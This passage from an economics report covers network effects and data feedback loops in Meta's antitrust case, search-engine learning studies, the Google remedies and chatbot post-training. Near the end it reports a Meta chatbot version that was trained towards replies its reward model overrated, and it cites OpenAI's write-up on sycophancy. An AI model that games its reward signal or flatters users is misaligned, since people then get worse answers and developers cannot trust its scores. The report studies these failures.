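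In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) used software to block Instagram or YouTube on people's Android phones. Participants moved to several different kinds of app, and also spent much of the freed time away from screens.

The Chicago figure is much weaker evidence than the TikTok survey. The challenge had no control group, and the students' total phone use rose by 13 minutes a day even though the challenge was meant to reduce scrolling, so something else may have been changing their habits. Two of the researchers, Leonardo Bursztyn and Matthew Gentzkow, also own shares in the company that organised the challenge, which Bursztyn founded and runs and Gentzkow advises.

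The TikTok survey suggests that experiments on individuals understate how well other apps could replace an established network if its users moved together. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that the evidence in the Meta case, which came largely from individuals, probably understated competition between social apps. But a ban removes everyone at once, whereas when a platform adds advertisements, each user decides whether to leave while most of her friends are still there. Rival apps are therefore less useful to her than they would be if everyone had moved.

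## Market and court records: advertising, entry and the case against Meta

Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use, so the record of Meta's pricing is mostly about advertising. Much of that record became public through the antitrust case that the FTC brought in 2020 and lost in November 2025. The trial also produced evidence about which rivals succeeded, which failed, and what people did when an app suddenly went offline.

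### How Meta turned users into revenue

The US District Court for the District of Columbia put Meta's advertising revenue at $80 million in 2009 and $161 billion in 2024. The 2009 figure looks too low, since Facebook's 2012 share prospectus gave $764 million for that year. By either figure, revenue grew far faster than the number of users. Facebook had almost 850 million monthly users at the end of 2011 and has more than 3 billion now.

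A platform's advertising revenue depends on the number of posts people view, the ad load and the price of each ad. Ad load on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. In Zhang and Xu's data, Meta's revenue per Facebook user grew by a factor of about 4.7 between 2013 and 2020. The periods don't quite match, but the higher ad load probably explains much of that growth. Higher ad prices, longer visits and the growth of Instagram would explain the rest.

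Tripling the ad load seems to have reduced the time people spend on Facebook only slightly. In Meta's experiment, people who saw no advertisements spent 7 percent more time there. If time falls in proportion to the increase in ad load, raising the load from a third of today's level to today's level reduces time by 4 to 5 percent, so people still see almost 2.9 times as many advertisements. This calculation applies a recent result to earlier years and leaves out any effect of one person's absence on her friends.

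Meta sets the ad load separately for each user. It tracks how often each person clicks on ads and whether ads make them use the app less, and it shows more ads to people who are unlikely to cut back. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) describes a "needy user rule" that lowers the load for users whose activity is declining. The platform in the worked example could collect only half of the benefit a new user brought to others, because it charged everyone the same price. A platform that can charge keen users more should be able to collect more than half.

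New features start with few or no advertisements. Meta did this with Facebook's mobile app, then with Stories and Reels, and showed more advertisements once people were using them. Facebook's new Friends tab, which shows only friends' posts, had no advertisements at the time of the trial. Rohlfs recommended this pattern for a new network, with a low price at first and a higher one later. It also suits a product without network effects that people need time to get used to.

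European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions of its apps. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, these cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than 0.01 percent of users have subscribed. The court compared this with Netflix, whose ad-free plan costs $17.99 a month. The comparison is weak because Netflix subscribers also pay for the films.

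Still, the low take-up is surprising. The payment experiment suggested that users value avoiding advertisements at about 40 cents an hour. At that rate, a subscription should be worth roughly its price to anyone who uses the apps for more than about 40 minutes a day, as many people do. Either the advertisements bother people less than the estimate implies, or people strongly resist paying for something they have always had for free. In the second case, Meta could have considerable pricing power through advertising but almost none through a fee. The court accepted evidence that users would flee if Meta started charging them.

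### Networks that lost their lead and networks that kept it

MySpace was the established social network when Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but by 2009 Facebook had passed it in the United States. At trial, Zuckerberg agreed that Facebook had built a better product. Facebook had also grown one campus at a time, so a new student found her classmates there even though far more people were on MySpace. And because most people had not yet joined any social network, Facebook could grow by attracting newcomers who had no contacts on a rival network to leave behind.

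Those conditions were gone by the time Google+ launched in 2011. According to a Meta document cited by the FTC, people whose friends were on Facebook had no need to go elsewhere. Google+ failed, as did a smaller network called Path. Both let people import their contacts, but a list of friends is of little use if the friends don't join. Meta went into what it called "lockdown" over Google+ and developed new features in response to Path, so even failed entrants made Facebook better for a while.

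Messaging apps had more success because they already had a network of users. According to the FTC, the social networks attached to the messaging services KakaoTalk and LINE beat Meta's in South Korea and Japan in 2012 and 2013. Meta later regained the lead in Korea, but its executives described messaging apps that turned into social networks as the biggest threat the company had ever faced, and in 2014 it bought WhatsApp for $19 billion.

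Facebook had already bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion. Instagram reached 100 million registered users in less than two years, and Zuckerberg wrote at the time that it could be "very disruptive" if it grew to a large scale. If Instagram had stayed independent, it might have overtaken Facebook, or the two might have divided the market. Facebook's long lead is therefore poor evidence of how durable a network is when nobody buys its rivals.

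X, formerly Twitter, has faced three rivals since Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Mastodon consists of many connected servers run by different people, Bluesky resembles the old Twitter, and Threads belongs to Meta. People could join Threads with their Instagram account and follow the same accounts there, and it gained 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in July 2023. Sign-ups are weak evidence that people have left X, since anyone can post the same message on both.

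An X executive testified that people use X to see what is happening in the world, and that it is not very good for keeping up with friends. Its users are therefore mostly strangers, who would find it hard to agree on which service to move to. This protects X, as it does Craigslist. Multihoming works against X, because journalists or politicians can add a second service without giving up their audience on the first. Together, these two forces seem more likely to divide the field among several services than to produce another monopoly.

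TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by the start of 2025. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. In 2021, Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were spending 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook as a result. Unlike Google+, which had offered a replacement for Facebook's network of friends, TikTok was something people could enjoy without having any friends on it.

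### The FTC's case

The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram belong to a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. The only other apps it included were Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. By its figures, Meta's share of this market had been at least 60 percent since 2011. It accused Meta of keeping this position illegally by buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

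The FTC pointed to Meta's profits as evidence of monopoly power. An expert witness calculated that Meta earned a return of about 36 to 41 percent, when investors would have required about 10 percent. Meta's own experts said it had no market power over advertisers, so the FTC concluded that the extra profit must come from power over users.

Judge James Boasberg was not persuaded. He wrote that a high return could also come from good management, risky investments that paid off, or technology that helps advertisers find customers. The FTC had not ruled out these explanations or shown that Meta earned more than other successful technology firms.

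He also noted that Meta's projected rate of return rose as the company moved towards videos by strangers, where it faces strong competition. If its profits came from a monopoly over friends' posts, as the FTC argued, they should have fallen.

This is a good objection to the simplest version of the FTC's theory. In another version, people open Instagram because their friends are there and then stay for the videos. Profits could then rise along with the share of video even if friends were still the reason people could not leave. The FTC made a similar argument by comparing Meta to a town's only supermarket, which would compete with pet shops if it started selling pet food but would still be the only place to buy groceries. Boasberg replied that people were already moving from Meta's apps to TikTok before Meta added Reels, so they were treating strangers' videos as a substitute for what Meta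 offered at the time.

The FTC next argued that Meta had greatly increased its ad load without losing much business, even though users dislike advertisements. Boasberg answered that the advertisements and the apps had both improved. People had become steadily more likely to buy something after seeing an advertisement, and Meta's policy was to raise ad load only when ad quality was rising. He added that Meta must already have been showing as many advertisements as was profitable, so it could profitably show more only if each had become less of a burden on users.

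That last step does not follow, because the most profitable ad load also rises if advertisers pay more for each advertisement or if users find it harder to leave. If one more advertisement in a person's daily feed would bring in 2 cents but drive away use worth 3 cents, Meta would not show it. If better targeting raised the price to 4 cents, Meta would show it even if the person found it just as annoying. More purchases per advertisement are evidence of better targeting, which certainly benefits advertisers but benefits users only to some extent.

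The FTC added that a firm facing competition would have let users keep more of the gain by improving its advertisements without showing more of them. Boasberg acknowledged that Meta's apps, though improved, might be worse than they would be under stronger competition. But he considered this almost impossible to prove directly, and the FTC had the burden of proof.

Finally, the FTC argued that Meta charges captive users a higher price, because it shows more advertisements to older and long-standing users, who are more likely to value the apps because their friends are on them. Boasberg agreed that Meta shows more advertisements to people who are less likely to cut back their use, but he noted that cinemas and airlines also charge different customers different prices. To him, this proved only that Meta could price above the cost of serving one more user, as almost every business can.

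He also found no consistent link between friends' content and advertising. Facebook Stories has the highest share of friends' content of any Facebook feature, but a lower ad load than the main feed. Comparing features can't show whether users who value friends' content see more advertisements, because Meta sets the ad load for each person and it can differ between users of the same feed. The FTC's expert admitted that he could not measure whether such differences were significant.

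### Market shares

Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Meta's apps. He preferred to measure shares by time spent, because most people use several of these apps and counting users would count the same person several times. Time also determines how many advertisements a platform can show. But watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph, so measuring time may overstate YouTube's importance.

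The table shows how much Meta's share depends on which apps count as competitors.

| Apps in the market | Meta's share of time spent | Meta's share of monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe (the FTC's market) | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| The same apps and TikTok | 54% | 59% |
| The same apps, TikTok and YouTube | About 30% | – |

In a market that includes TikTok but not YouTube, Meta's share of time spent was 58 percent in 2022 and fell afterward. Data from another source, which the court considered less reliable, showed a 2025 share of 42 percent. The court added that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a firm with a share below 75 percent. The FTC cited a legal textbook that accepts a share of 50 to 60 percent in industries with network effects.

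A lower market-share threshold for networks makes some economic sense, because a leader whose users can't coordinate may have more power than you would infer from its share. But the threshold matters much less than whether TikTok and YouTube limit what Meta can do to its users.

### When an app disappeared

Besides the payment experiment, the court relied on four occasions when people could not use one of the apps.

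| Event | What happened to other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018, 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |
| TikTok ban in India, from 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook had risen by over 60% and on Instagram by 150% |
| Meta outage, October 2021, several hours | TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
| TikTok offline in the United States, January 2025, about half a day | Time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72%, and on Facebook by 10% or 12%, depending on the measure |

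Meta's expert John List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier use of the apps had followed the same pattern. In that comparison group, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by only about 25 percent. By this estimate, the ban roughly doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram.

During the Meta outage, people went to TikTok and YouTube more than to Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor. This surprised the court because Reels was still new, so people were presumably missing their friends' posts more than videos.

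The FTC objected that none of these events resembled the test for defining a market, which is based on how users would respond to a small, lasting decline in a service's quality. Someone who can't open Facebook for an afternoon may watch videos until it comes back, but to keep up with her friends elsewhere she would first have to rebuild her network. The FTC also noted that 39 percent of the Facebook users in List's payment experiment reduced their total phone time. It said the experts' method would make the game Candy Crush a closer substitute for Meta's apps than Snapchat.

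The objection is strong for the two short outages of YouTube and Meta. It is weaker for India, where people had nine months to settle into new habits, although Instagram's launch of Reels in 2020 may have added to the increase. The court conceded that no evidence in the case measured the response to a small, lasting fall in quality. It relied instead on the consistency of the results and the absence of any measurements from the FTC.

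The bans show how much time TikTok takes from Meta, but because they removed all of TikTok's users at once, they give only indirect evidence of how many people would leave if Meta made its apps worse. People who turn to Instagram when TikTok is unavailable may still be slow to leave Instagram if it gets worse.

### How TikTok got past a network of friends

The most important change in the record is that people spend less of their time on friends' content and more on Reels. According to the court, friends' content fell from about 22 to 17 percent of Americans' time on Facebook in the two years to early 2025, and from at least 10 to 7 percent of their time on Instagram. The share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram over the same period.

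TikTok brought about much of this change. It overcame a lead built on friendships by learning from usage, without copying Facebook's network. More than 70 percent of the time people spend on TikTok goes to its feed of recommended videos. A new user can enjoy the feed on her first evening even if she knows nobody there, so the 44 percent barrier in the messaging example does not apply to her.

TikTok grew without becoming a good place to connect with friends. It encourages people to import their contacts, but an executive estimated that fewer than 10 percent do. Its Friends tab receives about 1 percent of the time people spend on the app. These figures support the FTC's claim that a network of friends is hard to copy, but they also show that a rival can take a large part of people's time without copying one.

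Facebook's network had also become less valuable with age. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, long-time users had lists full of people they no longer knew well, such as a friend from a summer camp years ago. People had also mostly stopped posting for everyone to see. Only about 5 percent of the people who use Facebook on a given day put a post of their own in the main feed. Meta's staff worried that they were running out of friends' posts to show. Fast, cheap mobile data had made it practical to watch videos anywhere, so learning from usage was not the only reason for the shift to video.

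TikTok also depends on a cross-side network of viewers and video makers. Part of that network came from Musical.ly, a video app already popular with American teenagers, which TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had bought and then merged into TikTok in 2018.

This kind of network protects its owner less than a network of friends does, because creators can easily multihome. They often post the same video on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, since each additional audience is worth having and takes little effort to reach.

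TikTok's lead in learning from usage did not keep rivals out either. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added its own short videos. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three services were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable" to users. To catch up, Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and also gave up advertising revenue, because Reels carried fewer advertisements than the posts it replaced.

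Few companies could have done the same. Meta could show Reels to billions of existing users and learn from what they watched, while a start-up would first have had to find viewers. Meta's network of friends could not keep TikTok out, but it probably helped Meta build its own data feedback loop.

### The appeal and what the ruling leaves open

Boasberg decided only what market Meta competes in now and whether it has a monopoly there, because he read the law as allowing the FTC to stop only current or imminent violations. He wrote that apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, or even when the FTC sued in 2020. TikTok had 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020, just over half its number in early 2025.

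The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026. Its main legal argument is that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). If the appeals court agrees, TikTok's later growth will count for much less. Observers expected the ruling to be difficult to overturn (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*).

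The State of Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief in support of the FTC, as did a group of economics professors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported Meta. In its August answer, Meta again stressed how few of the posts in its feeds come from friends (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

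The case will provide little evidence about messaging, whatever the appeals court decides. Both sides agreed that WhatsApp was outside the market, so the court did not examine how strong its network effects are. Yet friends now use private messages to share much of what they once posted publicly. As early as 2018, people sent 63 times as many messages on Facebook as they made posts. A recommendation algorithm can find a stranger's video that is more entertaining than a friend's holiday photographs, but it can't replace the friend in a conversation. Network effects may therefore remain strong in messaging even though they have weakened in the feed.

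## Measurements: what more usage data add in search and recommendation

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. Search engines also record what people search for and which results they choose, so researchers have studied the data feedback loop more closely in search than almost anywhere else. Competition authorities have argued that Google's data help keep rivals out, while Google says the benefits of extra data are modest. They disagree about how much results keep improving as a search engine gathers more data. Because search is free, it also matters whether people switch search engines to get better results.

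### How a search engine learns from clicks

A search engine records how often people choose each page after entering a given query. In across-user learning, it moves the popular choices up the list so that later users find what they want sooner. The engine can also use clicks from similar queries, which helps when few people have typed exactly the same words.

Suppose 60 percent of the people who enter a query want page A, 40 percent want page B, and the search engine puts the page with more past clicks on top. With one past click, it wrongly puts page B on top 40 percent of the time. With 90 clicks, this happens about 3 percent of the time, and with 10,000, almost never.

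Suppose the leading search engine handles 90 percent of all searches and a rival handles 1 percent. If people enter a query a million times a year, the rival receives it 10,000 times and ranks pages for it as well as the leader does. If people enter a query 100 times a year, the leader receives it 90 times and the rival once. The same search engine can therefore have a flat learning curve for common queries and a steep one for rare queries.

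Rare queries together make up a large share of searches. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, examined a year of searches on Microsoft's Bing and found that 38.7 percent were for queries entered fewer than 100 times.

### Less data, same algorithm

Large search engines usually have both more data and more engineers, which makes it hard to tell what the data contribute. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two. For the study, Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, ran one algorithm on the same queries with 12 different amounts of click data, from 0.1 percent of what it had to all of it.

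The queries came from German users in one week of April 2020. The most popular 0.2 percent of queries appeared about 72 times each on average. The rarest 95 percent appeared about once each but made up 74 percent of the traffic. Research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data, and raters thought them about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse, and they were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

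Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because training on less data would also have made Cliqz's algorithm worse. But the curve for rare queries may look steeper than it really is, because the experiment reduced each click count in proportion and rounded it down to a whole number. A page with a single click therefore lost that click at every data level below 100 percent, while removing half the data at random would have removed only about half of those single clicks.

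The 74 percent figure also depends on whose searches one counts. A query that appeared once among Cliqz's users that week could be one that Google receives hundreds of times. Queries are therefore rare partly because a search engine has few users, which is the disadvantage a new one faces.

Cliqz announced soon after the experiment that it was closing. Klein and colleagues can't say whether Google's data would have brought Cliqz's results up to Google's level. They conclude that sharing the leader's data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient. One of them, Jens Prüfer, had also co-written the model in which data leaders tip the market.

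An experiment in China, reported by Klein and colleagues, gives a sense of how much a market leader's data help a smaller search engine that is already operating. The smaller engine had been using the leader's search suggestions to help produce its own. When it stopped doing so for a random group of users, their click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

### Which data help

Two search engines with the same number of searches may still learn at different speeds. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. Their 2023 paper, *Complementarities in learning from data*, provides evidence that the engine learns more efficiently from these searches when it has more data on each person. For example, if someone has been reading about cars all week, her search for "jaguar" and click on a car maker's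 site reveal less about what other people want than the same click from someone whose interests are unknown. An engine that has her history can take this into account when learning from her click.

More data on each user can therefore speed up learning across users, and counting searches alone may understate a leader's advantage. This also complicates data sharing, because a rival that receives anonymous clicks without the personal histories behind them gets only part of what the leader has.

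Old data seem to matter less. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that, after pressure from policymakers, had shortened the time they kept records of past searches. They found little evidence that results became less accurate, which suggests that a newcomer doesn't need many years of records. However, a large search engine that deletes old searches still collects all its users' current ones, while a small rival has fewer of both.

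Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference between kinds of data in Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon collected more periods of sales for it, though by less and less. Having more products in the same category made hardly any difference, apparently because sales of one kettle, for example, are of little help in predicting sales of another.

A retailer therefore can't count on better forecasts from selling more products, and a new shop can build up a useful sales history over time. The study did not compare retailers with different numbers of customers, so it doesn't show how much a larger customer base would help. Shoppers benefit from better forecasts only indirectly, for example when a product is in stock.

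### Paying people to use Bing

The data feedback loop continues only if better results bring in more users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in the spring of 2024 on American desktop users, 96 percent of whom searched mostly on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches, and 1,461 people completed the study.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got instructions for setting it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group chose Bing, which means few of them were staying with Google just because switching was inconvenient.

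The researchers offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks, after which the group made the same choice without payment. Bing's share of the group's searches was 31 percent with an offer of $1, 64 percent with $10 and 74 percent with $25. Many people evidently have only a weak preference for Google, while some are very reluctant to give it up at any price the researchers offered.

In the $10 group, 58 percent of Google users switched, and a third of those kept using Bing after the payments ended. In a later survey of people who had stayed, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent that they had got used to it. (They could give more than one reason.)

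A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. About four in five accepted. Two months later, those who had switched still made 46 percent of their searches on Bing. Of the people who had stayed with Bing, 38 percent said they wanted to, and 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some of the paid participants by having the extension reverse the order of the ordinary results on each page. These users clicked the top result far less often and rated Bing lower than other participants. Yet Bing's market share among them fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Before the experiment, Google users seem to have expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

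### Defaults, habit and perceived quality

Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to model the US desktop search market as a choice between Google and Bing. The table shows their estimates of how Google's share and the benefit to users would change under different conditions.

| Change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
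| Everyone knows how good Bing is | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Everyone knows how good Bing is, pays attention and can switch at no cost | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |

Switching costs have almost no effect, since the researchers estimate them at less than a cent per two weeks. Inattention matters more, because about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. This includes some Bing users, so if everyone had to choose, including people whose browser starts with Bing, Google's share would rise slightly.

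The largest barrier in the model is that Google's users underrate Bing. Correcting this would lower Google's share by about 9 points. Default settings protect Google mainly by keeping people from trying Bing and finding that they don't mind it. Making Bing the default everywhere would move far more users, but it would leave inattentive people who strongly prefer Google much worse off.

Habit is harder to separate from perceived quality. Someone who stays with Bing after two weeks may have discovered that it is good or may have grown used to the page layout, and the main model does not distinguish between them. Either way, about three quarters of desktop users would still choose Google if all these barriers were removed.

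These estimates have limits. The participants were paid survey takers, younger and better educated than the average American, and the experiment excluded phones. The model also leaves out how Google would respond. The researchers have ties to both companies. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research, and Matthew Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation.

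### What Google's data would add to Bing

Allcott and colleagues estimated Bing's learning curve by following 43,991 search terms that had not appeared on Bing in the previous year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, defined as the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. That rate can change for reasons unrelated to learning, since people may lose interest in a news story after a few days, so they counted only the improvements that came from changes in which page Bing ranked first.

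By their estimates, doubling the number of past searches for a query raises its click-through rate by about half a percentage point. Going from 10 searches to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The rate keeps rising with more data, but each further half-point takes about twice as many additional searches as the one before.

With access to Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The experiment with reversed results suggests that this would have little effect on Bing's market share. Reversing the results lowered the click-through rate by 15.3 points and Bing's share by 3.4 points. In the same proportion, a 1.3-point rise in the click-through rate would add about 0.3 points to Bing's share among people who had tried it, or 0.8 points if the reversal's true effect on share was 9 points. People who never try Bing would not notice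 the improvement.

The study acknowledges that this part rests on stronger assumptions than the rest. It estimates the curve from new queries and extends it to popular ones. The figure also covers only search and click data, so it excludes other advantages of size, such as a larger index of web pages.

Bing is also a poor proxy for a newcomer, because it already has many searches to learn from. On the estimated curve, a start-up with a thousandth of Google's data on a query is ten doublings behind, or about 5 percentage points. That is about a third of the loss from reversing Bing's results. Cliqz's raters saw a large gap for rare queries, which is consistent with a small engine being much further behind Google than Bing is.

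The two studies differ more about popular queries. Human raters soon stopped seeing improvement in Cliqz's results, whereas Bing's curve suggests continuing small gains. Clicks from thousands of searches may reveal improvements that a person comparing two lists of results would miss. Such gains are real, but they are unlikely to make anyone switch search engines and even less likely to make anyone pay for one.

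### What the court found about scale and quality

The US government sued Google in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024. The US District Court for the District of Columbia later wrote in an opinion that Google had maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising "through exclusive distribution agreements". Google was paying about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones.

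Mehta found that these agreements deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. Thirteen months of Google's user data equaled more than 17 years of Bing's. In an analysis of 3.7 million different queries, 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. These figures show that Google's lead in data is largest for rare queries, where the Cliqz experiment found that data help most. They don't show how many users Bing would gain with the same data.

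The court also found that Google had the best search engine. It found, from Google's own experiments, that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue. That second finding is close to a direct measurement of pricing power over a free product, and the Meta trial never produced a comparable one.

Allcott and colleagues cite the same finding to support their result that users respond only weakly to quality. If that is right, Google can let its results get worse without losing many users, and a rival can't win many users by offering better results. Google's power would then come mostly from default positions and people's beliefs about the alternatives. Data may still have helped create those beliefs, since Google earned its reputation by giving good answers for many years. A two-month experiment can't measure how long that reputation would last if rivals'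 results were equally good.

### The data-sharing order

In September 2025, Mehta refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser and rejected a plan that could have led to a sale of its Android phone system. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default positions.

Google also has to give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index and some data on how users interacted with results. The order excludes Google's advertising data, and Google may charge only its marginal cost, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*. Competitors can also buy search results and search ads from Google on ordinary commercial terms while they build their own systems. The remedies last six years, according to FGS Global's *Judge's Remedies Decision in Google Search*. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival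 search engines a right to request search data from Google.

Courthouse News reported that Mehta issued the order partly to take away what Google had gained by breaking the law. That reason would hold even if data sharing led few users to switch to rivals. But whether the order helps rivals depends on how much data they receive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised the court for cutting back the government's proposals so far that both index sharing and user-data sharing might fail. It estimated that Google's index is at least ten times as large as its closest rival's.

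Allcott and colleagues modelled giving Bing Google's search and click data, but not its index or its results, and they did not model a small search engine. The near-zero effect they found is therefore not a forecast for the whole order. The order could matter more to a company that still lacks a usable set of results for rare queries, though that company would then have to persuade people to try its search engine.

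### The cross-appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data sharing (Berg, 2026, *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*). In May it asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. It also objects to the data-sharing remedy and to the order covering some generative AI products.

The government filed its own appeal because it wants a ban on payments for default positions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, argues that Mehta never determined whether such a ban was necessary to restore competition. The states that joined the case warned that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

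Both sides asked the appeals court to hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the government's October brief still listed no date. The court had not ruled by early December. Meanwhile, Google and the government were still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies.

The Bing experiment suggests that the dispute over payments matters more for market shares than the dispute over click data, because a new default makes people try another search engine. But the drop to 50 percent in the table overstates what a payment ban would do on desktop computers, because it assumes that Bing becomes the default in Chrome too. Google owns Chrome and doesn't need to pay to be the default there.

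## AI development records: how much improvement comes from users

A search engine gets a usable signal almost every time someone clicks on a result. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to learn from, and a chatbot can do most of what it does before it has any users. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They mostly use data from users in the second stage, post-training, which turns the model into a helpful assistant. Nearly all the detailed records of what usage data add come from the developers themselves, who have a reason to publish their successes.

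### From conversations to a better model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two main steps in ChatGPT's post-training. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Data from users can supply the prompts, the answers to imitate or the scores.

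Raw logs need a lot of work before they are useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of this work at Meta, which lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger create AI characters and chat with them. Meta filters the conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and limits each character to 3 percent of the sample so that a few popular ones don't dominate. Paid annotators then read the remaining conversations, choose the more engaging of two replies, and rewrite poor ones.

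Meta uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score. If two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The reward model scores replies, including ones that no annotator has seen. When two replies have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73 percent. Meta has its chatbots write several replies to a real user's message, keeps the best one if its score is high enough, and trains the next version to imitate it. Meta then uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Finally, it typically gives the new version to a random 10 percent of traffic for a week and compares the results with another 10 percent that keeps the old one.

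Users therefore mostly supply the conversations, while people employed by Meta or its contractors judge the replies. A rival could also hire annotators, but it would need its own real conversations for them to read.

### Why the signal is weak

Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem often can't tell whether the answer is right. Even trained annotators disagree about which reply is more engaging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A reward model trained on their choices matched their unanimous verdicts 71 percent of the time, up from 67 percent before training. It matched single annotators' choices only about 60 percent of the time, hardly better than before training.

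Few users give ratings. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, studied an assistant that the chip company NVIDIA provides to more than 30,000 employees. It received 495 thumbs-down ratings in its first three months, or about one for every 50 questions at roughly 2,000 questions a week. The team set out to fix two faults. The first, sending a question to the wrong specialist component, caused only 26 of the complaints. The second was misreading the question, and the team had to expand the few real examples it found into 5,000 synthetic ones.

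NVIDIA also had to remove personal information from the questions and answers before using them. Companies that sell AI to businesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic, generally don't train on those customers' data without their consent. Some of the most demanding work done with AI therefore never helps improve models for other users, though a model customised for one business can still learn from that business's own staff.

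The feedback loop between users and AI models is also often slow. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. A search engine, by contrast, can reorder its results as clicks come in.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot

Meta built 15 versions of its character chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025. It developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, using internal testers, annotators and a few small online trials. It compared each of the next eight with the existing version in a week-long test, and seven did better. The table shows two of the most successful versions and the one that did not do better. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" measures the amount of use among people who used them at all.

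| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had looked very promising in advance. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on internal test conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but no longer reliably. The version also used far too many emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning, so it improves the chatbot in smaller steps than its scoring system would allow.

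These tests compare whole versions, so the gains include everything else that Meta changed. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 percent in version 9, and a different reinforcement learning method added 1.5 percent in another test. The chatbot also became much better at staying in character, but most of that improvement came before the launch and needed only testers and annotators. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 7.5 percent in version 7, and then to 5.8 percent in version 8, the first after the launch.

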